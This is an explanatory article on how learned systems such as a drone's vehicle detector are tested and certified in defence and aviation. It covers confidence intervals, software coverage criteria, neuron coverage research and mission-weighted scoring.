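# Statistical Test and Evaluation of Machine-Learning Systems in Defence and Aviation

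## What is operational test and evaluation, and what is a learned system?

Test and evaluation means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging that data against stated criteria. Armed forces use it to decide whether to buy and field a weapon, vehicle or piece of software. Aviation authorities use tests, together with analysis of the design, to decide whether to approve an aircraft. In both fields, decision-makers see only a sample of the system's behaviour, such as flights in certain weather or against certain targets, and have to estimate from it how the system will perform in use.

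A learned system is one in which a model fitted to data, rather than rules written by engineers, performs at least one function. An example is a small reconnaissance drone that photographs roads, fields and woodland from above. A model on board draws a box around every region of each picture that it classifies as a vehicle, and an operator on the ground sees the boxes on a screen.

The model can miss a vehicle or draw a box around a shed or a boulder, so testers use two scores. Detection probability, called recall in machine learning, is the share of real vehicles that the model detects. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real. Suppose the drone passes 100 vehicles and the model draws 110 boxes, 90 of them around 90 different vehicles. Its detection probability is 90% and its precision is about 82%. The model assigns a number to each possible box, and the screen shows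 only boxes whose numbers reach a threshold chosen by engineers. Lowering the threshold lets the model detect more real vehicles but also adds false detections, so it tends to reduce precision.

### Developmental and operational tests

The company that builds the drone tests it first. Its engineers fly the camera over parked cars, measure how long the battery lasts, run stored pictures through the model and fix what they can. In US defence practice this is developmental testing. Contractors and the government both do it, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It is meant to give feedback on the design before production or deployment begins.

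An operational test is a test of the whole system in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions and the evaluation of its results. The aim is to learn whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". For the drone, that means using soldiers with ordinary training rather than the company's best pilot, and trucks under nets and trees rather than cars on tarmac. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which sets U.S. policy on such tests, also calls for equipment like what the factory will deliver, realistic threats, and the extremes of weather and terrain that matter to the mission.

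The two kinds of test are kept separate partly because developers have reasons to want a good result. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace the present arrangement to 1971, when Congress required the Defense Department to report operational test results. That year the deputy secretary also told the armed services to assign operational testing to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee this testing.

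Under the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until it has completed an initial operational test. A study based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they will also have when the system deploys in combat. The Director then gives an expert opinion, in a report, on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat. Officials must have this report before they decide on further production.

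This oversight has shrunk. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the Director's office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law does not require. In June 2026, GAO found that the office was still analysing its workforce and workload.

In US usage, a system is "operationally effective" to the degree that a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions against opposition. Effectiveness therefore depends on the soldiers as well as the drone. A detector with a high detection probability may still add little if it draws so many false boxes that operators stop looking at them. A system is "operationally suitable" to the degree that a force can put it into field use and keep it there. A drone can be effective on the days it flies and still be unsuitable because it spends most of the week under repair. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation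 Strategies* (2024) lists what testers measure to assess suitability, including reliability, maintenance, training, safety hazards, the user's workload and the user's trust in the system.

Both words describe qualities that vary with the conditions of use, so no single number for either holds everywhere. According to an older glossary from the National Academies, operational testing "assesses when and where the system will work."

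### Certification as a separate decision

Certification is a formal finding that a design meets a set of written requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Military systems need certificates too. The Department of Defense instruction gives safety, airworthiness, interoperability and nuclear certification as examples, and makes the programme manager responsible for determining which ones a system needs and when. Planners must schedule certification tests together with all other tests, so one flight may supply data for several purposes.

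The decisions remain distinct because they concern different properties. For example, a drone can be airworthy even if its detector misses half the trucks under trees.

Operational testing and civil certification also use different evidence. An operational test produces observations of the system in use. A civil applicant has to show that the aircraft's systems are safe. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the safety rule for systems on large aeroplanes, describes doing this mainly by analysis, with ground, flight or simulator tests where the effects of a failure need confirming. An applicant may propose another method.

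### Severity classes, failure rates and assurance levels

The analysis starts from failure conditions, which are states that affect the aircraft or the people on it and that one or more failures or errors caused or helped cause. The FAA sorts these conditions into five classes by severity and sets a lower acceptable probability for the more severe classes. A parallel scale of five assurance levels, A to E, determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software concerned.

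| Failure condition | Typical effect | Assurance level | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | A | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | B | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | C | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
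| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | D | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | E | No requirement |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour corresponds to one event in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The targets are orders of magnitude, and for hazardous and catastrophic conditions the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the target. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, even if the calculated probability meets the target. The FAA also generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic condition is improbable enough, because both the inputs and the method are uncertain.

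Analysts can estimate how often a pump or a sensor breaks and combine such rates into a figure for the whole system. Design mistakes are different because they are present from the first flight. In a simple system, engineers can look for these mistakes by testing every case. In a complex one, according to the FAA's circular, exhaustive testing may be impossible, either because nobody can determine all the system's states or because there would be too many tests. The accepted substitute is development assurance. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines this as the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The memorandum covers large aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and some classes of light drone.

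The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The trade article *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) gives the correspondence between severity classes and levels shown in the table above. The worst effect the software's misbehaviour could have on the aircraft determines its level. Level A has the most rigorous objectives, and level E has none. Applicants propose assurance levels for their functions and components in a certification plan, and the FAA has to agree to them.

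An assurance level therefore sets requirements for the work done on the software rather than a failure rate that the result must meet. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, reconstructed the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found that the argument at level D has two main premises: that the software's requirements faithfully refine those of the larger system, and that the finished code satisfies them. Neither premise includes a failure rate. The argument also depends on a separate safety assessment to produce sound requirements. Standards bodies and regulators have since begun to adapt this scheme to machine learning.

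The class of a failure depends on how the system is used. If the drone's detector only puts boxes on an operator's screen, a missed car does not endanger the flight. If the same detector chooses a clear spot for an emergency landing, the drone may hit a missed car and injure its driver. The model and its detection probability are the same in both uses, but the second needs far stronger evidence.

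### How a model learns from data

Most methods for testing learned systems were developed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that include the right answer. For the vehicle detector, the examples are aerial pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the vehicles. These boxes are the labels. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often millions, called parameters.

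Training begins with parameters that produce useless boxes. A program runs a batch of pictures through the model and computes the loss, a number that grows with the distance between the model's boxes and the labels. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this with the next batch, many thousands of times, without anyone writing down what a truck looks like from above. The engineers then freeze the parameters.

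A low loss on these pictures proves little by itself. A model with enough parameters can fit the peculiarities of its examples, such as the shadow pattern of one car park, and then fail on a new one. Engineers call this overfitting, and they guard against it by dividing the data:

- Training data are the examples from which the program adjusts the parameters.
- Validation data are examples that the engineers hold back and use to compare versions of the model, to choose the threshold and to decide when to stop training.
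- Test data are examples that play no part in any of these choices and serve only to estimate the performance of the finished model.

Engineers keep test data apart from validation data because choosing the best of many scores also selects for luck. Suppose they train twenty versions of the detector, each of which would find 85% of vehicles in the long run, and test each version on 100 vehicles in the validation data. If the versions' chance errors are independent, the top score will average about 91%, although the top scorer is no better than the rest. Its expected score on a fresh set of pictures would still be 85%. Scores also become inflated, though more slowly, when a developer keeps returning to one test set and adjusts the model after each result. An independent test set, which the tester keeps and the developer has never seen, prevents this.

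The word "validation" causes confusion because its meaning differs between fields. To a machine-learning engineer, it refers to this intermediate set of data. In the FAA's circular, validating requirements means confirming that they are complete and correct. In US defence testing, validating a simulation means checking how accurately it represents the real world.

Even if a test set is kept completely hidden during development, the score applies only to the kind of pictures in the set. If they were all taken on summer afternoons, the score doesn't measure how well the system performs at other times.

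### Operational design domain and mission profile

Two descriptions of the conditions of use help make that limit explicit. The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which the system, or its learned part, is meant to work. For the vehicle detector, it might be heights of 50 to 150 metres above the ground, daylight or dusk, visibility of at least two kilometres, and no snow cover. Similarly, the FAA expects equipment on conventional aircraft to work throughout the operating envelope in the aeroplane's flight manual and in the outside conditions that the aeroplane can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and rain. For a camera with a learned model, the domain must also cover conditions that matter little to conventional equipment such as a pump, including the angle of the sun and the colour of the soil.

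A mission condition is a combination of circumstances, such as night, rain and long range. The mission profile lists how often each condition occurs in use. Writers on software reliability call this profile the operational profile. For example, a unit might expect 60% of the vehicles it meets to be on open roads by day, 25% at the edge of woods by day, and 15% at dusk.

An operational design domain defines the conditions in which a system is designed to work, and a mission profile weights each condition by how often it is expected to occur. The two can cover different conditions. For example, a developer may exclude snow from the design domain of a drone that a northern unit will fly over snow for four months of the year. Tests inside the domain then don't measure how the drone will perform over snow. The frequencies in a mission profile are also estimates, and in war an opponent can change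 them, for example by moving trucks into the woods.

### Ninety detections in a hundred trials

A commander or regulator wants to know how a system will perform in future encounters, but a test measures its performance only in the encounters that took place. Suppose testers draw 100 encounters at random from the mission profile, each a single pass over a single vehicle, and the detector finds the vehicle in 90 of them. The true detection probability is the share it would find over an endless run of such encounters, which nobody can observe. The best single estimate is 90%, but chance affects the count. A detector with a true detection probability of 85% would find 90 or more vehicles in about one such test in ten.

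A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The Clopper–Pearson method, often called exact, is one of several ways to compute one for a proportion. It works directly from the probability of each possible count. If the true detection probability were 82.4%, only 2.5% of tests would produce 90 or more detections. If it were 95.1%, only 2.5% would produce 90 or fewer. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 82.4% to 95.1%.

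The 95% confidence level describes the method used to compute the interval. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh encounters and computed an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Saying that the detection probability has a 95% chance of lying between 82.4% and 95.1% would require a separate Bayesian calculation, which starts from a distribution of plausible values before the test and updates it with the data. The Department of Defense encourages Bayesian methods for combining evidence from successive tests.

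The interval also does not predict the result of the next mission. Even if the true detection rate is exactly 90%, a system that flies past ten vehicles will detect seven or fewer of them on about one flight in fourteen.

The calculation also assumes that the 100 trials are independent and come from the conditions of interest. A hundred consecutive video frames of one truck are close to a single trial, because whatever hides the truck in one frame will probably hide it in the next. A hundred passes in daylight give an interval that applies only to daylight. These faults don't show in the interval, which is the same for any result of 90 out of 100, whether the testers sampled well or badly.

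The lower end of the interval usually matters most when comparing a result with a requirement. If the contract requires a detection probability of at least 80%, the result supports the claim that the drone meets it. The same result would be weak evidence that the drone meets a 90% requirement, even though the score is exactly 90%, because a detector with a true detection probability of 83% could plausibly have produced it. More trials narrow the interval slowly, since its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. With 900 detections in 1,000 trials, the interval still runs from about 88% to 92%.

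## Why can a learned system not be tested like ordinary software?

The calculation behind a confidence interval uses only test results, not knowledge of how the system works inside. Engineers who assure conventional avionics software rely heavily on that knowledge. Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, they link each requirement to the code that implements it and check that their tests have exercised that code. Several of these links break down for neural networks, the models behind most image detectors.

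### How engineers assure conventional avionics software

Suppose the reconnaissance drone carries a conventional function that decides when to land. Its engineers start from a high-level requirement in plain text: the drone shall land at once if it is airborne and either its battery is low or it has lost its radio link. They add low-level requirements that settle the details, such as the voltage that counts as low, and write the code from those. They also record the links between requirements, code and tests. This traceability lets a reviewer find the requirement behind any line of code.

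Testers derive the tests from the requirements. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives two reasons not to derive them from the code. Tests based on the code cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot, and testers tend to accept whatever the code outputs as the expected result. The tutorial covers DO-178B, but its successor, DO-178C, kept the coverage measures described here.

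Software can pass all these tests and still contain behaviour outside the requirements. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the requirements-based tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no stated purpose.

The measure becomes stricter as the assurance level rises. Levels A to C require statement coverage, so every statement must run at least once. Levels A and B also require decision coverage, so every decision must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition, a single true-or-false element of a decision, can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay fixed.

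The landing decision has three conditions, and four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Airborne | Battery low | Link lost | Land? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the drone is airborne, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the battery in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the radio link. Tests 1 and 2 alone would achieve decision coverage. But if the programmer had reversed the last condition, so that the code checked for a working link instead of a lost one, the software would pass both of those tests and fail test 3.

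Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 2ⁿ tests for n inputs, whereas MC/DC needs at least n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in five airborne units, where two expressions had at least 36 conditions. At 100 tests per second, trying every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years.

Hayhurst and colleagues also explain why the industry relies on coverage. In their view, the usual statistical methods of quality assurance work well for physical devices but do not apply to software, and nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality. Coverage at least gives engineers a rule for when to stop testing.

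### Where the links break

The vehicle detector also has a high-level requirement, to draw a box around every vehicle, but nobody can refine it into low-level requirements that define a vehicle in terms of pixels. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a talk on future aviation standards, gives pedestrian detection as an example of the same difficulty.

In practice, the labelled pictures supply much of the missing definition. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, treat the data as the equivalent of low-level requirements in ordinary software, but they still find a gap between the stated requirements and the model's actual behaviour. The data can also specify the wrong behaviour. If the people who drew the labels skipped every burnt-out truck, a detector that ignores burnt-out trucks meets the specification, and engineers need a separate description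 of the intended behaviour to find the mistake.

Testers also face a related difficulty, the oracle problem. An oracle is a means of knowing the correct output for a given input. For the landing function, the text of the requirement is the oracle. For a new aerial picture, a person has to draw the boxes, and two people may disagree about a trailer without a truck or a pair of wheels under a net. Wiesbrock (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that one common response is metamorphic testing. Testers alter a picture in a way that should not affect the answer, for instance by darkening it slightly, and check that the boxes stay where they were. This gives them many tests without new labels, but a detector that misses the same truck in both versions will pass.

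Traceability fails because of how the network works. The network has layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results and, in common designs, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The code for this is short and would be much the same for a network that detects tumours. The two networks would differ in their weights, which a training program sets and people cannot interpret. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, therefore regard it as practically impossible to link particular weights to particular functions.

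DO-178C has a category for data files that change what software does, such as configuration tables. Engineers who use this category must verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small table but impossible for a large neural network.

Structural coverage has the opposite problem of being too easy to achieve. A picture of an empty field goes through the same multiplications and additions as a picture of a truck convoy. The main decision in the code is whether a neuron's sum is positive, and a single picture normally produces both outcomes many times. Because that decision has only one condition, MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. Full coverage is therefore no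 evidence that the network lacks unintended behaviour.

A learned system also has to be repaired differently. If the landing function fails a test, a programmer can find the faulty comparison, correct it and use the recorded links to decide which tests to repeat. If the detector misses a white van on snow, nobody can point to the place in the code where it went wrong, as Wiesbrock observes. Engineers can add pictures of white vans and retrain the network, but this may change any of its parameters, and the new version may miss vehicles that the old one found.

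A single miss also doesn't show that the detector is defective. Wiesbrock suggests that users may well accept one misclassification in 10,000 cases, and argues that the pass criterion must be based on statistics over many tests.

### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have looked for a structural measure that one picture cannot satisfy. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. For a test set T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t:

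coverage = (number of neurons in N whose output exceeds t for some input in T) ÷ (number of neurons in N)

If one picture activates 300 of a network's 1,000 neurons and a second activates 100 others, neuron coverage is 40%. High neuron coverage is much harder to reach than high code coverage. In three networks that classify handwritten digits, a standard test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

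The DeepXplore program also generates new test inputs, searching for ones that activate unused neurons and make several networks built for the same task disagree. When two networks classify one image differently, at least one must be wrong, so this method partly avoids the oracle problem.

Later measures, such as k-multisection coverage, are more detailed. Testers take the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data, divide it into k sections, and count how many sections the test inputs reach. A companion measure counts how often outputs fall outside the range.

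*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun et al., 2018) adapts MC/DC to neural networks. Its sign-sign coverage treats a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the outcome. To cover the pair, testers need two inputs for which the first neuron's sum has opposite signs, the other neurons in its layer keep their signs, and the second neuron's sum changes sign as a result.

This measure accounts for how neurons affect one another, but it requires a lot of computation. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of test inputs times the square of the number of neurons. For 1,000 pictures and 10,000 neurons, that is about 100 trillion steps.

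### Does neuron coverage find faults?

A coverage measure is useful as evidence if test sets that score higher on it also reveal more faults. The experiments have mostly been discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage had only a limited correlation with robustness, meaning resistance to small, deliberate changes in the input. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several measures and found many of them insensitive to how varied a test set was and how well it detected defects. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that faulty behaviour in unusual cases still turned up after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

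*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage may only show that the test data share the biases of the training data, because it means the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. If neither dataset contains snow, the network may have no neurons that respond to snow-covered vehicles, and the tests can reach full coverage without including any such vehicles. This objection would apply even to a better measure than neuron coverage.

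Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, a leading proposal from 2023, looks at whole layers and at how neurons' outputs vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that it lacks two basic properties of a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower the score and running the same tests in a different order can change it. They also questioned how the original experiments ranked test sets by quality.

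That last criticism affects the whole debate, since researchers need a list of known faults to judge a coverage measure, and it is unclear what counts as a fault in a neural network. In a NASA talk on European guidance, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat said that work had not yet begun on how to characterise machine-learning failures or how to represent faults. Many experiments use deliberately altered inputs in place of known faults. A weak link between coverage and robustness to such inputs gives a regulator little reason to accept coverage as evidence, though it does not prove that coverage is unrelated to the vehicles a detector misses in the field.

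Defenders of these measures have two main replies. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, gives the rationale that testers should look for neuron states that familiar inputs rarely produce, because those states are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar inputs. *NPC* (2022) concedes that it is unclear how the older measures relate to a network's decision logic, and proposes measuring coverage of the paths through the network that produce its decisions.

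The first reply is a fair argument for using neuron coverage to search for new tests, but it does not justify using a coverage score to decide that testing is complete. When engineers find a line of code that never ran, they can read it and ask what it is for, but they can learn very little from an inactive neuron. Other researchers look at the conditions in which the network is used instead of its structure, and count which combinations of weather, light and terrain the tests include.

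### The 2021 statement of concerns

The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International reached a similar view of the existing rules. In 2019 they formed a joint working group on AI, which grew to more than 500 engineers and researchers, with representatives of the FAA, EASA, NASA and the US Department of Defense.

The group's first major product was a gap analysis, which SAE International and EUROCAE published in spring 2021 as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and *ER-022* (2021), respectively. The group reviewed the software and hardware standards for aircraft and ground systems to establish why engineers "cannot reliably" use them for AI and what a new standard would have to add.

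Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the group's finding that traditional development assurance does not, on its own, give enough confidence in machine learning for aviation. Its concerns include the missing specification and the difficulty of tracing requirements. Some lie outside the code, such as gaps in the training data, which can lead to unintended behaviour that conventional checks are unlikely to reveal. Designers and users may also be unable to explain an output. The measures used for learned components are probabilistic, and engineers have to account for that uncertainty when they connect such a component to conventional equipment. The analysis was a preparatory step towards a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

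### Is a frozen model just software?

Some engineers think the contrast with ordinary software is exaggerated. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a model's outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". Once engineers have frozen the parameters, the same image on the same equipment should produce the same output every time. On this view, the trained model is fixed arithmetic that programmers can code and check like any other, and only how engineers obtained its parameters is new.

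Dmitriev and colleagues turned this view into a certification argument for level D, where a failure has only minor effects. They treat training as part of designing the wider system. The trained network, which no longer learns in operation, then enters software development as a finished set of low-level requirements, from which programmers write code. The high-level requirements remain ordinary text, and testers derive tests from them as usual. At level D, DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so applicants do not have to address the network's worst difficulties. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that such a network can meet every applicable objective. Their argument depends on the missing objectives, because from level C upwards applicants must show that their tests cover the low-level requirements, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible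 for a network.

Collins Aerospace set a precedent at level D with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed on a method for showing the network's compliance. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computation, so testers can use such an algorithm as an oracle and compare the two on as many inputs as they like. The vehicle detector is a harder case because no algorithm gives the correct boxes for an arbitrary aerial picture.

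Determinism also doesn't let testers infer much about inputs they have not tried. If the landing function works at a battery charge of 10%, engineers can see from the code that it will take the same branch at 9%. They cannot make that kind of inference about a network. Wiesbrock cites the well-known case of a network that classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon, and related work suggests that testers can always find counterexamples of this kind. The uncertainty comes from not knowing in advance which pictures the drone will take, because the detector's response to any one picture is fixed.

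Requirements for learned systems therefore tend to specify a success rate. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a model that must recognise an object with a probability of 98%. Tests can show that it does so on the test data, but engineers must also show that the other 2% of cases do not endanger the aircraft and that the rate will hold on new data.

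## How is a system scored against the conditions of its mission?

A success rate such as 98% means little unless testers state what they counted as a success and under what conditions they tested. The same detector's score can differ by ten points between two tests only because one had more daylight than the other.

### Detection probability, precision and false alarms

Commanders have several questions about the vehicle detector, and no single measure answers them all:

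| Measure | Calculation | Mission question |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | Real vehicles detected ÷ real vehicles present | If a truck is there, how likely is the drone to find it? |
| Precision | Correct detections ÷ all detections | If a box appears, is it worth sending a patrol? |
| False alarms per hour | False detections ÷ hours of flight | How much of the operator's time will false boxes take? |

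Precision depends on the number of vehicles in the area as well as on the detector. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles and produces 10 false alarms an hour. Over a supply route with 100 vehicles an hour, it makes 90 correct detections and 10 false ones, so its precision is 90%. Over a quiet border with two vehicles an hour, it makes 1.8 correct detections on average and still 10 false ones, so its precision drops to about 15%. An operator who learned to trust the detections on the supply route, and kept trusting them on the border, would be wrong about most of them.

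The rate of false alarms matters in aviation too. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of devices that tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft, gives the frequency of alerts in harmless encounters as the main measure of operational suitability. Needless alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust the system.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one opportunity to detect something. A drone may photograph a truck 100 times as it flies past. If the model finds the truck in 30 of those frames, its detection probability is 30% per frame, but the operator has probably seen the truck. The camera system in *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) declared a detection only after its software found an aircraft in the same small patch of the image for several successive frames. Such a rule removes false alarms that last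 a single frame, but it delays every detection and can miss an aircraft that the model finds only intermittently.

### Weighting the score by the mission

Suppose the detector finds 95% of vehicles on a clear day, 85% at dusk and 60% in night rain. Its overall score depends on how often each condition occurs.

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the frequencies of the mission conditions, and p₁, p₂ and so on the success rates in them. The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover the whole mission, so the frequencies add up to 1. The chance that a random encounter falls in condition 1 and ends in success is w₁ × p₁. Adding the chances for all conditions gives the mission-weighted score:

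S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum for self-driving cars, with failure rates in place of success rates. The operational design domain alone is not enough to calculate a score, because it contains no frequencies.

| Condition | Success rate | Share of tests | Share of mission |
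|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Dusk | 85% | 10% | 20% |
| Night rain | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| **Weighted score** | | **90.5%** | **79%** |

The testers would report 90.5%, and the unit in the field would see 79%. The same effect appears with language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the model's estimated reliability, though the mixes were illustrative and not measured from real use.

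The weighted score is an estimate, and its uncertainty follows from the same sum. If testers run n₁ independent trials in condition 1, the variance of the observed success rate there is p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁. Multiplying the rate by a fixed weight w₁ multiplies its variance by w₁². Variances of independent results add, so:

Var(S) = w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ

With 1,000 trials in the 80/10/10 test mix, the 95% margin of error around 90.5% is about 1.7 points. This interval is far from the mission's true 79%, and more trials in the same mix would narrow it but leave it centred near 90.5%.

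Testers can apply the mission weights to the same results afterwards and get 79%, but the margin grows to about 4.1 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from night rain, which makes up 40% of the mission but had only 100 trials. If the testers had divided the 1,000 trials 400/200/400, the margin would have been 2.3 points. They cannot reweight a condition that had no trials, because they have no success rate for it.

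An average can also be acceptable when the result for one group is not. Wiesbrock imagines an obstacle detector for trains that misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the groups are equally common, the average is about one miss in 100 million, and the detector could meet a requirement of that level even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes applying the requirement to each group separately. A commander might do the same for night rain if the unit's survival depends on how the system performs in those conditions.

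### Attaching probabilities to an operating domain

Three conditions are easy to weight by hand, but a real operating domain combines weather, light, terrain, range and many kinds of object, which soon produces too many combinations to manage. In 2026 Wiesbrock proposed a way to build a mission profile for a domain that large.

The proposal starts from a dispute between two competent testers. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker promises 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester measures 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, while the other measures 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so the classifier's accuracy there would be 90.7%. The testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results, but only if someone had first recorded how common cats and dogs are in Germany.

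Wiesbrock's model, a "probabilistically extended ontology", records such assumptions. An ontology is a formal description of the things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Engineers build and use the model in four steps:

1. They list what the system may meet and divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. A combination of classes is an abstract test case.
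2. They give each class a frequency, for example the share of railway lines that are urban.
3. They describe how properties depend on one another. Snow needs cold weather, and high-speed lines have gentler curves than urban ones. An algorithm then computes probabilities for the combinations that keep the stated frequencies and follow these dependencies as closely as the frequencies allow.
4. A program draws abstract cases at random from the result and fills in exact values. A "fast" vehicle, defined as one travelling at 50 to 150 km/h, might get a speed of 87 km/h. A simulator can then turn the case into pictures.

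The third step saves the most labour because the algorithm recalculates the probabilities when a class is added. A conventional model would need a table of each property's probabilities under every combination of the properties it depends on, and engineers might have to revise many of these tables to add one class.

Engineers also have to decide when to stop dividing classes. Cats, for example, can be divided into striped, spotted and grey, and each of those into short-haired and long-haired. Wiesbrock's rule is to continue until the system is likely to fail equally often on all cases within a class. If the drone's detector does much worse on wet roads than on dry ones, "road" is too coarse a class. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing as finely as is practical.

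The random draw makes it possible to say when testing may stop. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure probability. In Wiesbrock's simpler criterion, testers choose a margin d and run at least n tests:

n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂

Here p̂ is the observed share of failures, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system passes if p̂ is below p₀ − d. Suppose the limit p₀ is 2%, the testers expect a failure rate of 1%, and they choose a margin d of half a percentage point. They need about 1,540 tests, and the system passes if fewer than 1.5% fail. Since p̂ is unknown beforehand, they plan with the expected value and check the number of tests again afterwards.

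The other criterion limits both the chance of rejecting a system whose true failure probability p is well below the limit p₀, such as p₀/2, and the chance of accepting one whose true failure probability is p₀.

n ≥ [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² ÷ (p − p₀)²

The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of each mistake the testers accept. They need about 1,280 tests if p is 1%, p₀ is 2%, and they accept a 10% risk of rejecting the good system and a 5% risk of accepting the bad one. Both formulas assume that the tests are independent and produce enough failures for a normal approximation to work.

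Wiesbrock demonstrated the modelling on a simplified railway with tracks, signals, two crossing roads, a train and some cars. Several of the model's frequencies are uniform, and the cars do not slow down at crossings. A research project used an early version of the method to generate scenes for an object detector, but a detailed trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional methods have yet to be done. The method provides a way to organise a large set of frequencies but cannot make them accurate.

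### Where do the frequencies come from in war?

Civil aviation has good flight records. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, used mostly recorded flights to build statistical models of how aircraft encounter one another. Its *em overview* describes these models, which account for region, class of airspace and altitude. Traffic may change over the years, but pilots do not change how they fly to defeat a collision-avoidance system.

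An army preparing for war has exercises, intelligence estimates and records of earlier wars, but any of these may describe how an opponent used to behave. The army's own logs can also be misleading. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* points out that records of a system in use may contain few examples of important tasks, and that the feedback in them may be selective. The drone's log contains only the trucks the model detected, so it would similarly undercount trucks under trees, which the model misses most often.

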